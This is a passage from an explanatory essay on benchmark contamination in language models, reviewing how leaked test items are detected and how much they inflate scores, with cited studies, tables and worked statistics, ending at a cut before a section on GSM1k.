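Detection has become harder with reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and is adjusted to make the successful attempts more likely. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions, and then tested ten detectors. At first, a detector based on the model's loss separated leaked questions from the rest with an AUC of 0.75. This fell to 0.61 after a short round of reinforcement learning on clean problems, and approached chance with more training. The model's benchmark scores stayed inflated, which shows that it had retained the leaked material.

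Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far a training step can shift the model's probabilities. The AUC fell by 0.14 with clipping and by only 0.02 without it. They argue that clipping makes confidence rise faster on questions the model has not seen than on leaked ones, which closes the gap in confidence that detectors measure. Many kinds of reinforcement learning use clipping to keep training stable, so a developer could hide a leak unintentionally.

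They also leaked the questions in a final round of fine-tuning, on models that could already reason. Almost every detector then did about as well as guessing, because the models had also become more confident about the unleaked half of each benchmark.

This seems to conflict with the near-perfect detection of GSM8K in OLMo 2, which also went through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because Shi and colleagues scored the training text itself, while Wang and colleagues scored new answers from the model. Wang and colleagues used new answers because a developer would be unlikely to release the worked solutions it had trained on.

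Items can also leak during reinforcement learning, when the model gets a question and a reward for its own answers but no fixed solution to memorise. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that existing detectors did little better than guessing on such leaks, and that a new one, Self-Critique, raised the AUC by up to 30 per cent. On OLMo 2, however, Shi and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.47 for Self-Critique, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, look for traces of contamination in the model's internal layers and report better results than with detectors that use only outputs, but outsiders cannot inspect the layers of a closed model.

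### What would count as proof

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better detectors would not solve the problem. To prove that a model trained on the clock story, a tester would have to know how often a model that had not trained on the story would give it such a low loss. That would require training the model again without the story, which no outsider can do. Comparing the story with newer ones is a poor substitute for retraining, because newer stories differ in other ways. Comparing it with unpublished alternative versions is not much better. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could as easily have written about Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still give "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the web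 is full of reviews and fan pages that mention him.

Zhang and colleagues have lawsuits in mind, where it matters whether a company used one particular text. A tester can be less strict, because a forum thread in the training data that gives away the answer to an item contaminates that item even if the original text was not in the data.

Their argument does not rule out evidence that designers plant in advance, such as a canary string, which is a random sequence of characters put into the benchmark's files. Suppose the string is a nine-digit number, picked from a billion possible ones. The tester later ranks the possible numbers by the loss the model gives them, from lowest to highest. If the model never saw the files, the true number is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the probability that it comes among the first k of N is at most k/N. It would reach the top 1 per cent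 by luck at most one time in a hundred, and the tester can work this out without knowing anything about the training data. Honest developers can also search for the string and leave out the files that contain it.

But a canary marks only the file that contains it. Someone who posts the clock story on a forum is unlikely to copy the canary too. A developer who filters out files containing the canary may therefore still release a model that has learnt the answers without learning the canary.

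### The published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) introduced a test that uses the order of a benchmark's items as an accidental canary. Many benchmarks could just as well have been published with their items in any other order. The tester joins the items into one long text in the published order, measures its probability under the model, and does the same with the items shuffled. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any shuffle to get the highest probability, so the chance that it ranks above all of 999 random shuffles is 1 in 1,000.

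The test worked on models as small as 1.4 billion parameters and on sets of only 1,000 items that appeared a few times in training. Oren and colleagues applied it to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. In contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that on multilingual benchmarks, the test flagged every 7-billion-parameter model tested for contamination except the base version of Google's Gemma.

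The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order of the items is arbitrary. If a file keeps several questions about one passage together, even a model that never saw the file will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. The test also misses any leak that loses the order, such as items people post one at a time or a dataset the developer shuffles before training. It needs token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. A positive result can still be strong evidence of contamination, but a negative result does little to rule it out.

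### Masked options and the 2026 audit

In 2024, Deng and colleagues proposed a test that works even if a chatbot returns only text. The tester blanks out one wrong option of a multiple-choice item, tells the model which option is right, and asks for the missing one. With the clock item, the model would get the library, the school and the Vargas' house, and would have to supply "the town hall". The tester then calculates the share of items for which the model gives the exact words. A good reader could work out the right answer from the story but not that particular wrong option, so an exact match suggests that the model has seen the item before.

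However, some wrong options are easy to guess. A town hall is an obvious third building for a story with a school and a library. Some MMLU items ask whether two statements are true, and anyone given "True, True", "True, False" and "False, False" can supply the fourth option.

Reddy M and Karmakar used this method in an audit of six models in March 2026, together with two other experiments. They took 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject, and searched the web for the first 150 characters of each. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30 per cent of its 8-grams and the right answer. By this standard, 13.8 per cent of the questions were contaminated, ranging from 10.3 per cent in the humanities to 18.1 per cent in science and technology. Philosophy had the highest rate of any subject, at 66.7 per cent, but this was based on only nine questions.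 The search shows only what was on the web at the time, and a question found there may not have been in any model's training data. They calculated the effect on scores, rather than measuring it, by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

Next, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects, once as a paraphrase and once with descriptions in place of the key names. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent on the originals, 56.4 per cent on the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent on the versions with descriptions. Accuracy was 19.8 points lower with descriptions in both law and ethics, but with about 17 questions per subject, that is only three or four questions per model. A description can also be harder to follow than a name, even for someone who knows the subject. The breakdown by subject gives a different average on the originals, 66.0 per cent, although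 it should cover the same answers.

In the last experiment, the models had to fill in a masked wrong option in each of the 513 questions and, in a separate task, a long word removed from the question. Reddy M and Karmakar flagged a question if the model gave at least half the words of the option or the exact missing word. On average, they flagged 72.5 per cent of the questions.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy with descriptions | Wrong option, exact | Wrong option, at least half the words | Missing word, exact |
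|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 59.4% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 49.0% | 15.0% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 61.5% | 19.9% | 43.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 62.5% | 13.1% | 37.0% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 68.8% | 21.4% | 42.7% | 57.8% |

The 72.5 per cent is not a contamination rate, because a model trained to predict words can often fill in a missing word in a question it has never seen. Reddy M and Karmakar compare the results with picking a word at random from the whole vocabulary, which is far too low a baseline. The exact matches for wrong options, 14.2 per cent on average, are better evidence of exposure, though some will be lucky or easy guesses.

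DeepSeek-R1 has the strangest results: no exact matches, many shared words, and an accuracy little better than guessing among four options. Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that it has stored the gist of MMLU without the wording. But it is a reasoning model that writes at length, and a scoring program that failed to pick the answer out of a long reply would produce the same pattern.

They also report the same ranking of subject areas in all three experiments, with science and technology the most contaminated and the humanities the least. The web search and masked-option results follow this ranking, but the results from the rewritten questions fit it less well, since ethics, a humanities subject, was one of the two subjects most affected.

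### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by publishing their training data, as the makers of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 do. Companies that keep their data private sometimes report contamination of particular benchmarks. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-4 technical report that the model's training data included parts of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

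In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people had checked by hand. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes two findings that led to this decision. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. It had also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Zhang and colleagues accept such reproduction as proof that a model was trained on a text, provided the text is too long and unpredictable for the model to produce by chance, so a one-line correction to a program might not qualify.

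Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies that found no detection method reliable across all types of contamination, model access and training stages. Erik Arakelyan, a researcher, told Ananya in 2024 that "there's no way to prove or disprove" suspected contamination unless the company releases its training data. Contamination can sometimes be proved, for instance when a model recites a long solution or ranks a canary first among a billion numbers. Disproving it is much harder, because a model that recites nothing may still have learnt the answers from a translation. Ruling that out would require searching the training data by meaning as well as by wording.

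## How much exposure to test items raises a score

Finding a test item in a model's training data does not show what the item did to the score. The model may have met the story of the Vargas' clock once, early in training, and answer correctly only because it can follow the story. To measure the effect of contamination, researchers compare two models that differ in nothing else:

effect = score of the exposed model − score of an otherwise identical clean model

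If the model exposed to test items scores 80 per cent and the clean model scores 72, exposure raises the score by 8 percentage points, even if half the benchmark leaked.

### Estimates without a clean model

A commercial model almost never has a counterpart trained without the test items. To make one, the developer would have to remove the items, and any text that reveals them, from the training data and then pay for the whole training run again. Zhang et al. (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should at least publish their training data, or statistics on its overlap with the test, whenever they report results on a public test set.

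Developers often check for contamination by splitting a benchmark into items that overlap with the training text and items that don't, then comparing one model's accuracy on the two groups. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, mention that the developers of Llama 3 estimated possible gains of up to 8 points on one common-sense benchmark, PiQA, and 14 on another, HellaSwag. OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model did significantly better on overlapping items in the reading benchmark DROP when overlap was defined as a shared run of 13 tokens, but not when it was defined as a run of 20. The model still scored 81.1 on the items with no overlap. These comparisons can overstate or understate the effect of contamination, because overlapping items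 may be easier or harder for other reasons.

Release dates can also help detect exposure. If copies of a benchmark spread over the web after its publication, models trained on later text should give its right answers a higher probability. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) tested for this rise in a 4-billion-parameter model and found none. A search of 55 billion tokens of web text found overlaps with only 2 to 3 per cent of the items, mostly on source pages such as WikiHow rather than in answer keys. The search covered too little text to rule out leaks, but these results show that a public benchmark does not always have a detectable effect on a model.

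Other models show signs of exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes tests of four public base models on 20 benchmarks. After seeing a few items, some of the models wrote out other items from the same benchmark, complete with options and answers. The paper proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 items right, including 100 that leaked, its score falls from 80 to 70 per cent. A version of the model that had not seen the leaked items would probably still get some of those 100 right, so its score should lie between the two figures. This assumes that seeing the leaked items did not help the model with other items, but several of the experiments below suggest that it can.

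### Copies, model size and fresh text

For a proper comparison, researchers train smaller models and deliberately include test items in the training text. Bordt and colleagues trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch and scattered questions from seven benchmarks through the text. Depending on their group, questions appeared between 4 and 144 times, and another 10,000 never appeared. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the developers of a 2022 model called Chinchilla recommended.

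| Model size | Never leaked | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Including four copies of the test questions in the training data raised the largest model's accuracy by about 16 points, more than the 10-point gap between the largest and smallest models on questions neither had seen.

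Training on more text reduces the effect of exposure to test items. When the 124-million-parameter model trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies of the test items raised its score by 18 points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect any difference. Many released models train on a lot of text for their size (over ten times the Chinchilla amount for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3), so a few stray copies may raise their scores less than the table suggests.

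In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on translation with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They removed the roughly 10 per cent of test examples that were already in their training data. Then they trained a clean model and, partway through, branched off contaminated versions whose remaining training text differed only in the leaked test examples. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one.

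Leaking each sentence with its translation raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 BLEU points and the smaller one's by up to about 9. The average effect was 2.5 times as large in the larger model. Leaking only the original sentences, or only the translations, had little consistent effect. Gains on the leaked test set were up to 26 points larger than those on a newer set that had not leaked, so better translation ability alone does not explain them.

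The factor of 2.5 probably reflects more than the difference in model size. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 40 tokens per parameter for the larger model and 325 for the smaller. Bordt and colleagues' results suggest that so much other text should have weakened the effect of exposure in the smaller model, whatever its size. Kocyigit and colleagues say that 325 billion tokens was probably too much for that model.

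They also leaked translations from Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had deliberately left out of the training data. Even 100 copies hardly changed the scores. A leaked answer seems to help little when the model has learnt almost nothing about the language of the question.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The test set has 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions, and totals 1.4 million tokens. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. That is heavy exposure, since 100 copies make up about 2 per cent of the largest model's training text.

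The loss on the test solutions reacted much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the formula

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation used in training, and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. They fitted E, C₀ and α separately for each number of copies. For clean training, E was 3.594. With even a single copy of the test set, almost all the models had a lower loss than that, so by this formula no amount of clean training could have matched them. The result depends on extrapolating from five small models, and it concerns the probability of the published solutions. At one copy the models still solved almost no problems.

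### What later training does to a leaked item

The effect of a leak shrinks if training continues on other text, and researchers call this shrinkage forgetting. Bordt and colleagues leaked questions to the 124-million-parameter model during one stretch of training. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found a great deal of forgetting, but the effect of 144 copies was still statistically significant at that point.

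The gain from training on test items also fades in larger models. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and added four benchmarks to its training data, four times each. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average. They then trained it for 13 per cent of the remaining schedule, and 87 per cent of the gain disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. Whatever a piece of text added to the parameters shrinks along with them. The fraction left after a number of steps is the product

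(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ)(1 − γ₃λ) …

where λ is the strength of the decay and γ is the size of each training step. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.0003 throughout, about 5 per cent is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, forgetting was faster than this product predicts. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the product to estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40 per cent of its training data by the end, and the largest Llama 3 model the first 10 per cent. They call this a heuristic, since early text also influences the course of later training.

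A model needs to train on new text to forget leaked test questions. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the model's advantage on the leaked questions levelled off above zero. The effect of a leak also depends on how the copies are spaced. Kocyigit and colleagues found that scores rose by as much as 60 BLEU points right after a concentrated leak and then fell, while copies spread evenly through training had the largest effect at the end. Bordt and colleagues also found that evenly spread questions had the strongest lasting effect. Even spacing is the more realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their data.

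The translation results do not necessarily contradict the claim that models can forget a leak completely, because Kocyigit and colleagues trained the larger model on only about 1.4 times the Chinchilla amount after their earliest leak. Bordt and colleagues still saw an effect at about that stage, and it took much longer to vanish. These results offer little reassurance about items that leak during post-training, because little training follows in which the model could forget them.

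Further training can lower a contaminated score while the model improves. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, which differ from the test problems. This reduced the loss on the test solutions for models that had been trained on fewer than ten copies, and increased it for models trained on more. On problems with changed numbers, the loss usually fell even for the contaminated models. They became better at predicting solutions in general while losing the ones they had memorised.

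### Long answers and short ones

A model that has memorised the right letter for a multiple-choice item needs to produce only one token, while reciting a solution to a MATH problem may require hundreds of correct tokens in a row. If the model has a 99 per cent chance of getting each token right, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37 per cent of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2 per cent of the time. This may partly explain why four copies were enough to raise scores in Bordt and colleagues' experiment, while Schaeffer and colleagues saw little change below about 100 copies.

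The chance of a slip also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature to 1 divided the scores of models trained on a thousand copies by up to 40, but only about halved those of barely contaminated models. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45 per cent of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400.

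The further a model gets into a memorised solution, the higher the probability it usually assigns to the next correct token, whereas the simple calculation assumes the same risk of error at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the average loss at token t as roughly E + A·t^(−α), where this E is the loss that remains however large t gets. If E is clearly above zero, the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the risk shrinks so quickly that the chance levels off, and the model can recite very long solutions. Requiring long answers therefore gives some protection against memorisation, but not if the model has seen the test set hundreds of times.

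### Does the gain survive rewording?

Researchers disagree about how much exposure to test items raises a score. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems but kept the numbers, models trained on the original problems did no better than models that had not seen them, solving at most 0.04 per cent. They concluded that the gains on the original problems came from memorising the text and involved no mathematical reasoning.

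Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, got a very different result with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 records that included 100 GSM8K problems, and used another 100 as a control. Accuracy on the leaked problems rose by 25 points relative to the control problems in the original wording, and by 19 points in paraphrases the models had never seen. An estimated 76 per cent of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, with an interval from 50 to 113. Fine-tuning also damaged the models' arithmetic, so some of the relative gain came from accuracy falling less on the leaked problems than on the control problems. This was partly the case for OLMo-2-1B, which lost 34 points on the control problems in one run.

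The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the models differed in initial ability. Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models could solve practically no MATH problems, so even the contaminated ones had no problem-solving ability to use when the wording changed. Opoku and Banahene's models had already been through post-training and could solve some school problems, so they could perhaps recognise a familiar problem in new words. The test items also leaked at different stages of training, and no experiment has varied the stage and the model's initial ability separately.

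The effect on accuracy also depends on the form of the leak. Opoku and Banahene leaked items from ARC, a set of school science questions, with answers in the form "Answer: A." Accuracy on those items fell relative to the control, because the scoring method compared the probabilities of each option's full text and the model had learnt to favour whichever option came first. When they instead leaked each question with the text of its right answer, accuracy rose by 49 points on the leaked items and by 24 points on versions that reworded both the question and the options.

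Singh used 2,048 programming tasks whose answers could not be worked out. Each task gave a code and four values, and only the training data showed which value belonged to the code. For each model and type of task, he trained two add-on sets of parameters, called adapters, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. He could therefore compare results on every task with and without exposure. Without exposure, the models scored about 25 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, although each answer had appeared 64 times in training.

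The gain remained when Singh reworded the tasks and renamed their tables and data fields. But the code stayed the same in every version, so a model could look up the value by the code and ignore everything else. A gain that remains after rewording therefore shows only that what the model stored does not depend on the exact text, not that the model has learnt to solve anything.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

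In the experiments so far, the leaked texts were the test items themselves. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training texts that differ from a test item in wording but have the same solution. They call a text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, which includes texts that pose a more general problem. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. They found that the training data of the open model Olmo 3 contains a function that does the same job with different names and a different method.

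They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1 per cent sample of its pretraining data, a total of about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned the texts and the test items into vectors. For each item in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took candidates from the closest 0.1 per cent of each training dataset. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each candidate duplicated the item, and a stronger model checked the pairs that Gemini accepted.

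Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Spiesberger and colleagues regard these figures as lower limits, since they sampled so little of the pretraining data and their judge missed 30 per cent of one kind of CodeForces duplicate. However, a single false match is enough to count a problem as duplicated. A judge that wrongly accepted one pair in a hundred would find at least one false duplicate for 63 per cent of problems after checking 100 candidates for each. The second check reduces this risk. The closest match alone was a duplicate for about 90 per cent of MBPP items but only 28 per cent of CodeForces problems, so the CodeForces figure of 76 per cent is less certain than the MBPP figure.

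The developers of Olmo 3 had filtered their training data for test items. Most such filters look only for shared strings. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran the Olmo 3 filter on the duplicates they had found, it caught 5.8 per cent of those for CodeForces and 0.1 per cent of those for MBPP. No standard method caught more than 6.5 per cent, and all of them together caught 10.9 per cent for CodeForces and 0.6 per cent for MBPP.

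The search also found exact duplicates of at least 49.5 per cent of the items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the error.

### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how semantic duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with step-by-step answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original items of both halves. The third benchmark was the murder-mystery part of MuSR. A program builds MuSR's long stories from logical plans, so the researchers could make a duplicate by writing a new story around the same plan. For each benchmark, they chose a related one as a control. If training raised the score on held-out items of the same benchmark but not on the control, they called the result shallow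 generalisation.

| Benchmark and duplicates | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, new story | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% | 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
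| MBPP, new solution | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, scores rose as much for mysteries the model had not seen in any form as for those it had seen. On MBPP, exact copies mainly raised scores on the copied items, while semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves of the benchmark. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely changed the scores, and heavily altered versions lowered them.

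Chai and colleagues found similar variation when they compared a clean 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a version trained on each leaked item three times. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, accuracy rose by 69 points on the leaked items and 59 points on other items. On MMLU, it rose by 44 points on the leaked items and 7 points on others. One possible explanation is that a model can learn a general approach to TruthfulQA, such as avoiding the popular answer, while a leaked MMLU question about anatomy is little help with one about world history.

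Half a benchmark is an unrealistically large leak, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran another experiment at what they call the natural rate. They had found that 40 per cent of the 0.1 per cent of training examples closest to an MBPP item were semantic duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. They built a fine-tuning set of 10,000 ordinary examples, replaced 500 of them with four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR mysteries, and trained three base models on it for ten rounds. On the other 125 mysteries, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored 11.4 points higher than the same models trained on the clean set, and Qwen3-8B scored 9.9 points higher.

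The gain is statistically significant for all three models, but the rate is "natural" only in a qualified sense. It comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises are widely duplicated, whereas the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, one in twenty fine-tuning examples was a MuSR mystery. For Olmo 3, there was no gap after five rounds, and part of the final gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent.

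The claim that the gains are shallow depends on controls that Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge are weak. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent when guessing would give about 24. A model that scores so close to chance may improve at reasoning without getting more items right, though Qwen3 did improve modestly on True Detective. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, the set of programming problems used as the control for MBPP, was the only control both closely related to its benchmark and within the model's reach. Semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, which does not fit the claim that the gains are shallow.

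### Practice or contamination?

The MuSR result is hard to explain if contamination is only recall. The model could not have solved the unseen mysteries by reciting what it had memorised, because their plans and stories were different. It must have learnt something that applies to new cases, but if the controls are right, what it learnt does not help with other kinds of mystery.

The model may have learnt a procedure, like the short pamphlet in Levesque's thought experiment that enables someone to add any list of numbers. A procedure for MuSR's mysteries would work however the program filled in the details, but fail on mysteries with a different structure. Or the model may mainly have learnt how to present its work. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers could teach a model how long to reason and how to state a conclusion, and the two Qwen models gained 5 to 8 points from fine-tuning on clean examples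 alone. In that case, the earlier score understated what the model could do, and some of the gain attributed to contamination only corrects that underestimate.

Either way, the result complicates the inference that a model that answers these items would answer most items of the same kind. The inference holds for murder mysteries from MuSR's program, but it may fail for the broader class of stories that require reasoning, which a MuSR score is supposed to represent.

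A student who works through past papers, as teachers recommend, is in a similar position. The student learns which methods come up and how to lay out an answer, and a good mark on new questions reflects real ability. A good mark is weaker evidence if the examiners reuse an old question and only change the train to a bus. Still, examiners can usually assume that a student who does well on an algebra paper can do algebra elsewhere, because few people could master the papers without learning the subject. Nobody knows whether that assumption holds for language models, which can practise on thousands of variations of the same question.

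The definition of a semantic duplicate does not distinguish exposure to a test item from ordinary practice. Suppose the training data contains a story in which a choir lends a drum to a theatre, a fire breaks out and the porter carries the drum to a bakery. A model that learns to say where the drum ended up can answer the question about the Vargas' clock, so the story is a semantic duplicate of that question. So are countless other stories in which somebody moves something, and a model could hardly learn to read without encountering some of them. Flattening a nested list is just as ordinary for programmers. Every MBPP item has a duplicate, but this may mainly reflect how basic the items are. A duplicate helps more when the solution depends on a single unusual idea, as it can in a hard CodeForces problem. Spiesberger and colleagues found fewer duplicates of the harder CodeForces problems.

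It seems better to draw the line according to what the tester wants to conclude from the score. To claim that a model can solve MuSR's mysteries, a tester needs only mysteries that the model has not seen, and practice on others does no harm. The tester who claims that the model reasons well about stories in general has to show that the gain from practice carries over to other stories. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark next to each result for this reason, and they warn against reading their findings as proof that language models' progress is an illusion.

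Practice also affects comparisons between models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" for the growing use of knowledge about tests in choosing training data. They do not consider this malpractice, since it need not involve test items, but it distorts comparisons when some models have had more of it than others. Newer models score higher on MMLU than older ones that used the same amount of computation, but they found that this advantage disappeared once they adjusted for training on the test task. Apparently, the newer models were better prepared for MMLU's kind of question but did not get more out of their computation in general.

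## Testing with new and altered items

If a model may have been trained on a benchmark's items, test designers can use different ones. They can keep items private, write them after the model's training has ended, generate them from templates, reword old ones or change the rules of a familiar task. These methods are all meant to restore the secrecy that Shieber's calculation requires, but most do less to meet his other condition, that the tester draws the questions at random from a definite collection.

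### Ways to get an unseen item

A model cannot have stored the answer to a question that nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. But to test a model on private items, either the developer must hand over the model's parameters, which companies rarely agree to, or the tester must send the questions to the developer's servers, which gives the developer a copy. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe TRUCE, a 2024 system in which a trusted third party or a secure computing environment brings the model and the questions together. They object that such arrangements limit how often anyone can run a test and put developers of open models at a disadvantage, because testing costs money. Outsiders also can't check private items for mistakes. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, suggest keeping the items secret but publishing how experts wrote, checked and scored them.

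Test items newer than a model's training data need not be kept secret when testing that model. AntiLeakBench, for example, automatically builds questions from facts that have recently changed. However, the tester has to trust the developer's stated cut-off date, and a question written this year may still be an old one with its details changed. Once published, the items can also enter the training data of the next model. The tester then needs new ones, which makes it hard to compare scores from year to year.

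Templates can produce many new items with little effort. If the clock story has blanks for the family, the object and the two buildings, then 20 families, 20 objects and 20 buildings give 20 × 20 × 20 × 19 = 152,000 stories, and a computer can draw from these at random. A model that has stored the answer "the school" will fail most of them, but a model that has learnt to answer with the second building will pass them all. A high score therefore supports few conclusions beyond this template.

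Rewording items takes even less work, since a language model can do it, but it only rules out that a model depends on the exact words. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, about three quarters of the gain from leaked items carried over to paraphrases. Al-Lawati and colleagues add that rewording can change an item's difficulty, and that models have already trained on some of the changes used to disguise items, such as shuffled options and renamed program variables.

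A tester can also keep the question and change the rules. In base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, 27 + 62 = 100. A model that recites the familiar base-ten answer will write 89, so the question tests whether the model can follow a procedure in an unfamiliar setting. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because people who understand addition also make more mistakes in base nine. The tester needs people's scores for comparison, and should check separately that the model knows how to count in base nine. Contamination affects this design too, since textbooks explain base nine and any popular set of changed rules will become familiar.

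### Reading a fall in the score

Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 1,000 old items right and 84 per cent of 1,000 new ones. Some difference is to be expected by chance, because another thousand items of the same difficulty would give a slightly different score. The standard error of the difference measures this:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,000) ≈ 0.015

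p₁ and p₂ are the two scores, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, which gives a fall of 6 points plus or minus 2.9. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of about 3 to 9 points, and it is unlikely that there was no fall. With only 100 items in each set, the interval would run from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 3.

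The formula assumes two separate samples. If the new items are altered versions of the old ones, the tester can compare them in pairs and get a narrower interval. If the model gets 80 items right only in the old form and 20 only in the new form, for example, the fall is still 6 points, but the interval runs from about 4 to 8. However, items made from the same template may not be independent. If 1,000 items come from 100 templates, and the model gets either all ten versions of each template right or none of them, the items are no more informative than 100 questions.

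Once chance is out of the running, several explanations remain:

- The model has stored answers or solutions to the old items.
- It has practised on similar material, or its developers chose the version of the model that did best on the old benchmark.
- The new items are harder, perhaps because they have larger numbers or more steps.
- The new items contain mistakes or ambiguities.
- The prompt or the scoring program suits the old items better.

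Giving both the old and new items to people helps to detect harder or faulty items. So does testing a model from before the old benchmark came out, since it can't have practised on the old items. Neither check distinguishes memorised answers from the effects of practice. A model may have seen the old items even if its score doesn't fall on the new ones, because a model that can solve all the problems anyway will do equally well on both sets.

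### GSM1k, a newly written copy

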